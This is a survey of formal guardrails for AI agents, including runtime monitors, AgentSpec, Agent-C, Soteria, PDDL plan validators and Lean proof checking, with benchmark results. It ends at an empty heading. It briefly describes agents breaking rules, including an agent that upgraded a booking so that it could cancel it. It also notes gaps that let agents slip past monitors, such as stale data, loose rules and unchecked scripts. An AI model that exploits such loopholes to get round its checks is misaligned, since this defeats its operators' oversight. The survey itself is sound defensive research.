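In τ²-Bench, a widely used test with simulated customers, the airline agent is forbidden to cancel a ticket once the passenger has flown any part of it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent can break this rule. The rule appears only in the agent's instructions, and the cancellation tool does not check it.

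A monitor is a program that sits between the agent and the airline's database. Suppose a customer who has flown to Rome asks for a refund on the whole return ticket, and the agent proposes to call `cancel_ticket(ticket = 481)`. The monitor holds the call, looks up ticket 481 and finds that the customer has already used the outward flight. It blocks the call and sends the agent the reason, so that the agent can explain the problem to the customer. If the ticket were unused, the monitor would let the call run and add it to a history of the session, which later checks may need.

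*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in general terms. The monitor works out what state the call would lead to, tests that state against the policy, and either commits the change or discards it. Some monitors can also replace a call by having the model generate a different one, much as a shield replaces a robot's action. All of this assumes that neither the agent nor an attacker can switch off the monitor or edit its rules.

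### From argument checks to data tracking

The simplest rules concern only the call and the records it refers to. The rule about flown flights takes one line of code:

```
before cancel_ticket(user, ticket):
    require  ticket.user == user
    require  the passenger has flown no part of the ticket
```

The other line, an example from Hong and colleagues, stops one customer from cancelling another's ticket. Code can almost as easily require confirmation before every cancellation, or show the customer a fixed summary afterwards instead of one the model writes. Like shields, these checks fail if their inputs are wrong. If the airline's database records departures an hour late, the agent can cancel a ticket during that hour for a flight that has already left.

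Permissions determine which tools an agent may use. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) shows why it is safer to forbid everything except what a list allows. In its hypothetical example, an email assistant has rules that cover only reading and answering messages. The assistant reads an email, leaks a password and sends its reply, and the monitor misses the leak because it records only emails. If the rules instead forbid everything except reading and answering messages, the leak violates them even though nobody anticipated it, provided that every action passes through the monitor. When an agent delegates work to sub-agents, another rule can prevent them from receiving permissions their parent lacks.

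Some rules are about order, so the monitor needs the history as well. An airline may require the agent to identify the customer before cancelling anything. In temporal logic, the rule amounts to this:

```
for every step t:
    if the call at t is cancel_ticket(k),
    then at some earlier step the agent called authenticate_user,
    and the result was the owner of k
```

Whether a monitor reports a violation can depend on the order in which it logs events. Barke and Murali give the example of a rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. If an agent lends the resource to a sub-agent, the monitor might log the release before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes, and only the first order satisfies the rule.

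The most expressive rules track where data came from. A monitor can label a file confidential, give the same label to every copy or summary of it, and block any message that would send labelled data to an outsider. Programmers often write such policies in Datalog, a relative of Prolog, because a few rules can describe how labels spread through any sequence of actions.

### AgentSpec and Agent-C

AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun presented in 2025, is a small language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition to test and a response, such as blocking the action. Checking a rule takes milliseconds. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code and all hazardous actions by agents that control robots.

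Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, found AgentSpec less reliable for customer service, where it failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. They note that its rules can constrain an agent's actions but can't refer to the data behind the tools. This may explain the failure, since the airline's database records whether a passenger has flown, but the agent's history may not include this.

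Their own system, Agent-C, lets rules query that data. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the history, translates the history and the rules into logic, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the session can still end with every rule satisfied. If not, Agent-C discards the call before it runs and has the model generate another.

Some rules require an agent to do something later, such as close every file it opens. Leaving a file open doesn't break this rule while the session continues, because the agent may still close it. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C can only record that the session ended in error, because a monitor that stops forbidden actions can't make the model carry out a required one.

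Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They compared it with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an agent is following a policy written in English. Qwen3-8B is a small open model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the strongest models at the time:

| Model and guardrail | Retail: obeyed the rules | Retail: obeyed and completed | Airline: obeyed the rules | Airline: obeyed and completed |
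|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 23.5% | 11.3% | 34.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaGuard | 69.2% | 7.2% | 65.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, AgentSpec | 85.8% | 29.4% | 65.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, Agent-C | 100% | 42.1% | 100% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |

Agent-C scores 100% for obedience by design, since it never runs a call that breaks its rules, so the task completion figures are more informative. The small model properly completed more than three times as many tasks with Agent-C as without it, while the strong model gained only a few points. The strong model benefited more when customers were malicious. In 17 such retail tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task in 29.4% without a guardrail and in none with Agent-C. With a larger Qwen model, Agent-C lengthened an ordinary session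 by about 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds.

### Uncertain facts and early warnings

A rule about confidential data only works if the monitor can tell which data is confidential. Often it relies on a learned classifier's estimate of the probability. Solko-Breslin and colleagues show how the monitor can fail if it simply treats everything above 50% as confidential. Suppose an agent tries to send the contents of two messages to an outside service, and the classifier puts the chance that they are confidential at 45% and 25%. Both are below the threshold, so the monitor allows the agent to send them. Yet the chance that at least one is confidential is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

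Their own monitor keeps the probabilities and calculates the risk of the whole sequence of actions. In one of their examples, an agent redacts file a, merges the result with file b, and wants to email the merged file to another company. Two Datalog rules describe how the merged file could be sensitive:

```
sensitive(merged) :- sensitive(a), redaction_failed.
sensitive(merged) :- sensitive(b).
```

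File a is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file b with probability 0.2, and the tool that redacts file a fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, file a contributes a risk of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. But the tool may fail on the kind of sensitive data that file a contains, which raises file a's contribution to 0.1. The two kinds of leak may also never occur together, in which case their probabilities add up to 0.3. A monitor that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would stop the email under this worst case but allow it under independence.

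Calculating the worst case exactly means considering every combination of facts, and each new fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead use an upper bound that is quick to compute. They prove that it is never below the true worst case if the input probabilities are right. On recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, their monitor blocked every action whose risk was over the allowed limit and almost nothing else, taking 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. However, they generated the probabilities at random and used only runs small enough to check the answers with an exact calculation. In long runs that merge a lot of data, the upper bound can rise to 100%, which would make the monitor block safe actions.

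*ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the probability that an agent will break a rule, so that it can warn before this happens. It records many past runs, groups the situations into a limited number of states, and estimates how often the agent moves from one state to another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose a household robot has turned on a stove. In past runs, at each step with the stove on, the robot stayed in the kitchen and left it on 80% of the time, turned it off 15% of the time, and left the room with it on, which is forbidden, 5% of the time. The chance that it will eventually leave with the stove on is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. A monitor with a limit of 20% would raise the alarm while the robot was still in the kitchen.

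ProbGuard estimates what the agent will probably do, whereas a probabilistic shield assumes that the agent will act as safely as it can from now on. This makes ProbGuard better suited to warnings but leaves it without a firm guarantee. According to Dantas and colleagues, it warned of violations in driving tests up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and agents still completed 80.4% of the tasks. However, it needs many recorded runs, and a new version of the agent may not behave like the old one.

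### How many rules simple code can enforce

Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security and found that 85% contain no verifiable requirements. Sixty-one percent have no stated requirements, and another 24% give only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining it. When the researchers tried to infer the missing rules from the tasks, they found contradictions. In one task, an agent must refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a sales lead is qualified, but in another task from the same benchmark, it must answer almost the same question.

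They then took three benchmarks and sorted the requirements into those that code could enforce and those that it probably couldn't:

| Benchmark | Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 51 | 42 |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 |
| MedAgentBench | Assistant for medical records | 57 | 34 |

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Of those 93, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly of a call's arguments. The other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or data tracking. The sample is small, and MedAgentBench came without a safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had language models write one. Excluding its requirements, code could enforce 59 of 69, or 86%. These results suggest that researchers may have concentrated on elaborate logics when most companies could start with a few lines of code.

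The remaining requirements cover things such as tone, invented information and common sense. One τ²-Bench rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but no code can reliably recognise every way of asking. Hong and colleagues suggest the cruder substitute of blocking the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". This is easy to enforce, but customers would have to know which word to use.

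### The effect on violations and completed tasks

In their last study, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without these guardrails. The agents had the full policy in their instructions both times:

| Test and model | Tasks | Broke an enforceable rule, no guardrails | Completed, no guardrails | Completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
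| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, violations fell to zero in every test. This was guaranteed because the same code blocked and counted violations, and it covered only enforceable rules. CAR-bench's separate score for following the whole policy, which relies partly on a language model's judgement, rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

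Guardrails didn't lower task completion in any of the four tests, contrary to the common objection that they stop agents from getting their work done. The gains on τ²-Bench could easily be due to chance, but those on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are statistically significant. The MedAgentBench gain is smaller when measured against the original benchmark, where the agent wrote its own database requests and completed 64% of tasks. Hong and colleagues had replaced those requests with eight separate tools, which lowered completion to 59% before the guardrails raised it to 67%. The difference between 64% and 67% isn't significant.

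Judging from the session records, a blocked call seems to help because the error message names the rule and the reason. The agent can then try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result.

### The verifier-tax study

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. In the guarded version, the model planned each action, proposed it, and then acted as a verifier that could reject it and give reasons. After three rejections in a row, the action went ahead anyway, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of guarded sessions.

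Their main measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking any rule. It differs from the ordinary success rate, which also counts an agent that gets the right result by improper means. The verifier stopped up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings:

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Completed, verifier with rules | Safe success, verifier with rules |
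|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Planning and verification also made the agents use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax, while Dantas and colleagues use the term for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely, which they attribute to blocked agents trying other improper routes. That can't be the whole explanation, because safe success was just as low or lower without a verifier. The table shows that the verifier did little good, but it doesn't show that blocking made anything worse.

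### Why the results differ

Sah and colleagues had a small language model verify the actions it had proposed, using different instructions for the check. They observe that such verifiers often fail to distinguish tools that identify a customer, which the agent should use, from tools that change the customer's data. They recommend replacing these verifiers with coded checks, but they did not test symbolic guardrails.

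Model size alone doesn't explain the difference. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-5, and stronger models do better, but Kamath and colleagues got safe completion rates of around 40% from Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either model in the verifier-tax study. The benchmark can't explain the difference either, because both studies used τ-bench's airline and retail tasks.

Feedback probably matters less than it seems. The agents in the verifier-tax study also received reasons when the verifier rejected an action. Sessions with rejections but no technical errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for sessions with neither, so a rejection usually didn't cause an agent to fail. But nearly all these successes involved a violation that the verifier had let through. A coded check always catches the violations it was written for, and its error message never cites the wrong rule.

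Differences in measurement explain part of the gap. Sah and colleagues audited every session for several kinds of violation, including some the verifier recognised poorly. Hong and colleagues counted only violations of rules that their code enforced, so an agent with a perfect record in their study might still fail the stricter audit. The simulated customer was a 7-billion-parameter model in Sah and colleagues' study and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Kamath and colleagues' study, and a confused customer can make a task harder to complete. Even without guardrails, Qwen3-8B completed 11% to 12% of tasks properly in the Agent-C tests, compared with at most 2.6% for the two models in the verifier-tax study.

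The best evidence that coded rules improve safe completion comes from comparisons within the Agent-C study, which kept the model, tasks and customers the same. On retail tasks, the judging model DynaGuard reduced Qwen3-8B's safe completion from 11.3% to 7.2%, while the coded rules of AgentSpec and Agent-C raised it to 29.4% and 42.1%. On airline tasks, DynaGuard helped a little and coded rules helped much more. Settling the question would require applying the stricter audit to agents with coded guardrails.

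Dantas and colleagues rated nine main claims in this field using GRADE, a scale from medical research. They gave seven of them the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The seven include the verifier tax, ProbGuard's early warnings and the 100% compliance of Agent-C and AgentSpec in narrow domains. Each rests on one or two studies. The review doesn't include Hong and colleagues' study, which adds some support for coded rules. The uncertainty is mainly about how much such rules help in practice, because the way a correctly written check works already guarantees that it blocks the calls it forbids.

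### Why general-purpose agents are harder to cover

All of these successes involve agents with a fixed set of tools. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks, and only five include verifiable rules that apply across tasks. All five test narrow agents, although 55 of the 80 test general-purpose agents, such as those that operate a computer or browse the web.

An airline's developers can go through its agent's dozen or so tools and decide what each may do. A general-purpose agent may have only a mouse and a keyboard, which it can use to cancel a flight, delete a folder or send an email. The monitor detects a click at a certain position on the screen, and whether that click cancels a ticket depends on the page. Developers can write a rule for a particular button on one website, but that rule won't cover other websites.

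Agents that write their own programs cause a similar problem, because a monitor can track data only if it has a description of what each command does to that data. Solko-Breslin and colleagues could supply descriptions for simple commands such as copying a file, but they had to work out some others by hand, and they consider it impossible to describe in advance the arbitrary scripts that real agents write. Users could review the scripts that the monitor can't analyze, but people who have to approve dozens a day soon stop reading them.

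## Planning languages and checkers for plans that language models write

A monitor that checks one tool call at a time can block a bad step, but it doesn't check whether the steps so far can lead to the goal. An agent might change a booking and charge the customer for it, then find that the rules forbid the step these changes were meant to allow. Checking the whole plan before running it would avoid this. Planning researchers already had a formal language for describing actions, and programs called validators that check plans written in it.

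### Checking a plan by hand

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. In the STRIPS tradition, a state is a list of facts, and anything not on the list is false. If an action's preconditions are all in the current state, the action can run, and the result is:

```
next state = (current state without the deleted facts)
             plus the added facts
```

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier actions produce, and every goal fact holds at the end.

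PDDL puts the actions in a domain file, and the objects, starting facts and goal in a problem file. In a world of toy blocks, the action of moving a block from one block onto another could look like this, where a question mark shows a placeholder and "clear" means that nothing is on top:

```
(:action move-onto
  :parameters   (?b ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (on ?b ?from) (clear ?to))
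  :effect       (and (on ?b ?to) (clear ?from)
                     (not (on ?b ?from)) (not (clear ?to))))
```

Two similar actions cover moves to and from the table.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, gave GPT-4 a tower of five blocks. From top to bottom, it was b5, b3, b4, b2, b1. The goal was to have b1 on b2, b3 on b5 and b4 on b1. GPT-4 proposed six moves, and these are the first four:

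| Step | Move | Preconditions | Stacks afterwards, top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b5 to the table | b5 is clear: yes | b3 b4 b2 b1, and b5 |
| 2 | b3 onto b5 | b3 is clear: yes. b5 is clear: yes | b4 b2 b1, and b3 b5 |
| 3 | b4 to the table | b4 is clear: yes | b2 b1, and b3 b5, and b4 |
| 4 | b2 onto b5 | b2 is clear: yes. b5 is clear: **no** | none, the plan fails |

Step 2 had already put b3 on b5. If GPT-4 had moved b2 to the table instead, all six moves would have worked and reached the goal.

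A validator does the same bookkeeping. The standard one, VAL, dates from 2004.

### The model writes the problem and a planner solves it

Liu and colleagues' system, LLM+P, uses a classical planner called Fast Downward to do the planning instead of GPT-4. A human expert writes the domain file, and GPT-4 turns a request in English into a problem file. Fast Downward then finds a plan, which GPT-4 translates into English.

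The LLM+P paper tested the method on 20 tasks in each of seven domains, such as mixing cocktails and changing tyres. GPT-4 alone produced a correct plan for 24 of the 140 tasks, and LLM+P for 97. Without an example of a finished translation in the prompt, LLM+P solved none of the tasks. In one file written without an example, GPT-4 made up a predicate and left out the fact that object b1 was on the table.

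A planner can also look for the lowest-cost plan. Liu and colleagues asked a home robot to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. The planner had the robot throw away the can on the way to the pantry, for a total cost of 22. GPT-4's own plan sent the robot to the pantry first and then back for the can, for a total cost of 31.

Most of LLM+P's failures came from faulty problem files. In a floor-painting domain, it solved none of the 20 tasks, partly because the files left the tiles disconnected and the planner could find no route between them. That kind of error is easy to notice. A wrong goal is harder to notice because the planner still returns a valid plan, but for the wrong task. GPT-4o often wrote wrong goals in the Planetarium tests, though newer models rarely do on short puzzles.

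### The model plans and a validator sends back errors

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) have the model propose a plan and use outside programs, which they call critics, to test it. If a critic finds a fault, the model receives feedback and tries again. The feedback can range from "try again" to a list of every fault.

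Kambhampati and colleagues had good reason not to trust the models' plans at the time. On PlanBench, their set of planning problems, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked on average. The best of six models solved 59.3% of the block-stacking tasks, which had at most five blocks. In a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which gives the actions and objects misleading names, no model solved more than about 4%. Renaming makes no difference to a planner, so they concluded that the models were probably recalling plans rather than working them out.

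The models of that period were no better at checking. When GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to problems similar to map colouring, its results got worse, because it failed to recognise correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones.

With VAL as the critic, up to 15 rounds of feedback raised the success rate to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in a delivery domain, but only to about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. Any plan the loop returns has passed VAL, so the system is sound with respect to its model of the actions. It isn't complete, since the language model may never propose a plan that works.

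Kambhampati and colleagues argue that critics are easier to combine, though they concede that a classical planner, where one exists, can need far less computation. A planner needs the whole problem in one formal language, but separate critics can check the budget, the timetable and the legality of each step, and a person can be one of them. NASA plans its missions in a similar way, with each specialist confirming that they have no objection. On a travel-planning benchmark, GPT-3.5 had produced acceptable trips 0.7% of the time, and ten rounds with such critics raised that rate about sixfold.

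*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a successor that Kambhampati co-wrote, runs checks while the model is still reasoning, rather than on the finished answer. At intervals, the program starts a copy of the model and asks it what has been decided so far, such as the moves made in a maze. Code then tests those decisions against the rules. If it finds an error, the program discards everything the model wrote after that point and has the model resume from there with the feedback. Calls that change data must wait for the check. After too many failed corrections, the system gives no answer.

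A frontier model writes the checking code from an English policy. In one version it also writes proofs that the code matches a formal version of the policy, so people need to review only that formal version. In a mode of τ²-Bench without a simulated customer, these checks raised the share of telecom tasks that the small model Qwen3-30B completed from 32% to 87%. The weak point is the copy's report of what has been decided, because if the report is wrong, the code tests the wrong facts.

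### How well models now plan unaided

The claim that language models can't plan is out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These are much harder than PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of over 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In the last column, random strings replace all the names:

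| Solver | Solved, of 360 | Solved with names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified a familiar puzzle despite the scrambled names, so some of its success could come from memory. But it did so in only four of the eight domains. In the other four, it failed only 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved before the names were scrambled.

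Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in a domain about tightening nuts, where the best planner solved 38. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 of 45, while LAMA solved 34.

Two other papers support the same conclusion. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and two planners 48 problems in each of two domains, with a limit of 300 seconds. GPT-5.2 solved them all, while Fast Downward solved 27.1% in one domain and 14.6% in the other. The researchers chose problems that were hard for planners, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that the model can solve problems on which a planner runs out of time. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used PlanBench again and found that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% with or without a PDDL pipeline. The pipeline still helped GPT-5.4 a lot, bringing it to 100% on three of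 four task sets, and raised GPT-5-mini from 76.6% to 91.6%.

Familiar names still help some language models plan. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the predicates in Blocksworld step by step, and a language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Corrêa and colleagues' results suggest that the strongest models depend much less on familiar names.

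The case for having an external planner find the plan is now weaker, but it still holds in part. Planners run on a single processor core and often need only seconds, whereas the language models need large clusters of graphics processors. Planners are also still much better at finding the shortest plan. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini usually put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch, which is valid but often takes more moves than necessary.

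Given enough time, a complete planner can also show that no plan exists. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found that open models of up to 27 billion parameters are weak at recognising this. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were better at telling whether an action is possible and what state it leads to, but hardly better at telling whether a goal can be reached. This could matter for safety, because an agent that doesn't realise a task is impossible under the rules may keep looking for a way to do it.

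The case for external checkers has become stronger. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and VAL was needed to identify which ones. When a planner fails, it returns no plan, but a language model that fails may still return a long list of plausible steps. Even valid plans can be long, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729 steps, which would be tedious to check by hand.

### Soteria

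VAL checks one fixed sequence of actions. An airline agent can't write such a sequence in advance, because the right actions depend on what the database returns. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a branching plan, then proves that every path through it obeys the rules.

The plan is a guarded transition system, which is a flowchart with formal conditions on its arrows. Each state makes at most one tool call at a time before moving to the next, and a guard decides which branch to take. This is a simplified version of their example, a plan for cancelling a booking:

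```
start:   booking = get_reservation(id)         go to age
age:     hours = hours_since(booking.created)  go to decide
decide:  if hours <= 24                        go to cancel
         otherwise                             go to refuse
cancel:  cancel_reservation(id)                stop
refuse:                                        stop
```

The plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown part of the ticket, in which case the ticket can't be cancelled. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and tries to prove three properties before any tool runs.

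Each tool has a contract, which consists of a precondition on its inputs and a guarantee about its results. The verifier collects all the facts known at each state. At "cancel", for example, these include that the booking is at most 24 hours old and that the guarantees of the two earlier tools hold. Together, the facts must imply the precondition of `cancel_reservation`.

**Progress** requires that every state be reachable and that at least one guard be true at every branch. If the guards were "under 24 hours" and "over 24 hours", a booking exactly 24 hours old would leave the agent stuck, and the proof would fail.

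**Policy compliance.** The verifier keeps an imaginary log of all calls, with their order, inputs and results. Wherever the plan can stop, each rule must hold for the log. The rule about flown tickets is roughly:

```
for every cancel_reservation(id) in the log,
there is an earlier check_not_flown(id) that returned "true"
```

On the path through "cancel", the log contains a cancellation but no such check, so Dafny rejects the plan. The model receives the name of the broken rule and has up to eight retries to repair the plan. The verifier also tracks which results each value came from, so a rule can require a refund amount to come from the booking record and prevent the agent from making one up.

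Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of proved sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool and rely on its contract. With this library, 65 of 68 plans passed every proof within the allowed retries, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

The language model may ignore the plan when carrying it out, so a proof about the plan doesn't guarantee what the model will do. Soteria therefore adds a monitor like those used for single tool calls. If the agent tries to cancel without checking for flown segments, the monitor blocks the call and names the missing check. The agent also sees the rest of the plan as a flowchart, and the program removes branches as they are ruled out, so the agent can find a permitted way to continue. If a tool's result breaks the tool's guarantee, the program stops the run, because the proof relied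 on that guarantee.

### What Soteria achieved

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: τ²-Bench's airline and retail tasks, and Toolathlon, which has long tasks with files and documents. They compared Soteria with an agent without guardrails, a language model that judges each call, and two rule-based monitors, one of which was AgentSpec. Soteria had no violations with any model, while the best baseline result was 93% of tasks without a violation. These are the results for two of the four models:

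| Model and benchmark | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, best baseline | Completed without a violation, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
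| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Across all models and benchmarks, Soteria's success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points above the best baseline. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks. Without a plan, this model often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. Soteria's plans specified which change to make and when.

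The proofs contributed less than the paper's title suggests. He and colleagues added the components one at a time on the airline tasks. Proving the plans reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor, which came after the sub-plans, brought both counts to zero. Proving the plans raised the share of tasks completed without a violation by two points with GPT-5.4-mini but did not raise it with Gemini. The monitor later added 10 and 24 points, respectively.

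The guarantee therefore comes from the monitor, and the plan mainly helps the agent finish its task. The 93% figure understates what a good monitor can do without a plan, because He et al. didn't test Agent-C, which also never runs a call that breaks its rules.

Most results come from a single attempt at each task. In a smaller test with five runs and only three retries, Soteria completed 50.8% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting tasks completed with violations, Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with Soteria than without guardrails. Soteria also costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan at every turn. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 instead of $0.32.

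"No violations" refers only to a set of 98 rules. A language model drafted these from the policies, and He and colleagues inspected them clause by clause and wrote the missing rules by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. They used the same rules to block calls and count violations, so an error in a rule would not show up in the score.

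One of their examples shows how a rule can fail to serve its purpose. An agent without guardrails upgraded a booking to business class because business tickets can be cancelled, and then cancelled it. They call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their cancellation rule only requires that an earlier lookup showed business class or another valid ground. As written, the rule would seem to allow the same trick if the agent looked up the booking again after the upgrade.

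### Where plan checking breaks

A validator relies on the action descriptions, where small errors are easy to miss. For example, the `move-onto` action near the start of this section doesn't require the block and its destination to be different, so a plan can put b5 on top of b5. A validator would accept this move because all the preconditions hold. A language model that searches for short plans might well find such a gap. Dantas and colleagues warn that checking a plan against a wrong PDDL model gives false assurance.

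Descriptions can also leave things out. In Corrêa and colleagues' example delivery domain, a truck can drive between any two connected cities, so a plan can pass VAL even if a real truck following it would run out of fuel halfway. Soteria detects some errors of this kind, but only after a tool has run and its result contradicts its contract.

Classical planning also assumes that the starting state is completely known. If the problem file puts the soup can on the side table and somebody has moved it, the plan is still valid, but the robot will reach for a can that isn't there. Branching plans help with unknowns that the author expected, such as the age of a booking, but not with facts that the author didn't think to look up.

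VAL can check a fixed plan of over a thousand steps. It is harder to prove that every possible course of events is safe, because each two-way branch can double the number of paths. Some methods merge many of these paths, but Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle only 5 to 30 actions. They found no study that exhaustively checked tasks such as large software repairs, which can take hundreds of actions.

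Soteria also rejects any plan that returns to an earlier state, so it can't prove anything about a plan to retry a payment until it goes through. Many agents don't have a complete plan to check, because they choose each step after seeing the result of the last. Their developers can still use a monitor, but they can't be sure, before the agent takes its first irreversible step, that it has a plan it can finish within the rules.

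## Proof assistants that check mathematics and programs written by AI

Mathematical proofs and finished programs suit formal checking better than an agent's plan does, because they are complete before anyone relies on them. A proof assistant is software for writing proofs in a formal language and checking every step. Language models now write formal proofs that run to millions of lines, too long for anyone to read, and a fairly small program checks whether each one is valid.

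### Statement, proof term and kernel

Most of this work uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Here is a short Lean theorem, that "q and p" follows from "p and q":

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement. The letters p and q stand for any two propositions, h is a proof that both are true, and the conclusion comes after the last colon. The second line is the proof term, an expression that builds the required proof from the available ones. `h.right` is the half of h that proves q, `h.left` is the half that proves p, and `And.intro` joins the two.

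The kernel is the part of Lean that checks such terms. It works out what the term proves and compares the result with the statement. If the author had written `h.left h.right`, the term would prove "p and q", and the kernel would reject it because the statement requires "q and p".

People rarely write long terms by hand. They use tactics, which are small programs that construct terms. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* proves 2 + 2 = 4 with a tactic called `decide`, which produces a tiny term and leaves the arithmetic to the kernel. A tactic or a language model that writes the whole proof may have bugs, but the kernel checks the finished term. A correct kernel will reject a bad proof even if its author, human or machine, is careless or dishonest. As de Moura writes in *Lean*, "You only need to trust the small kernel". The reader still has to check that the statement is the right one.

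### The proofs of autumn 2026

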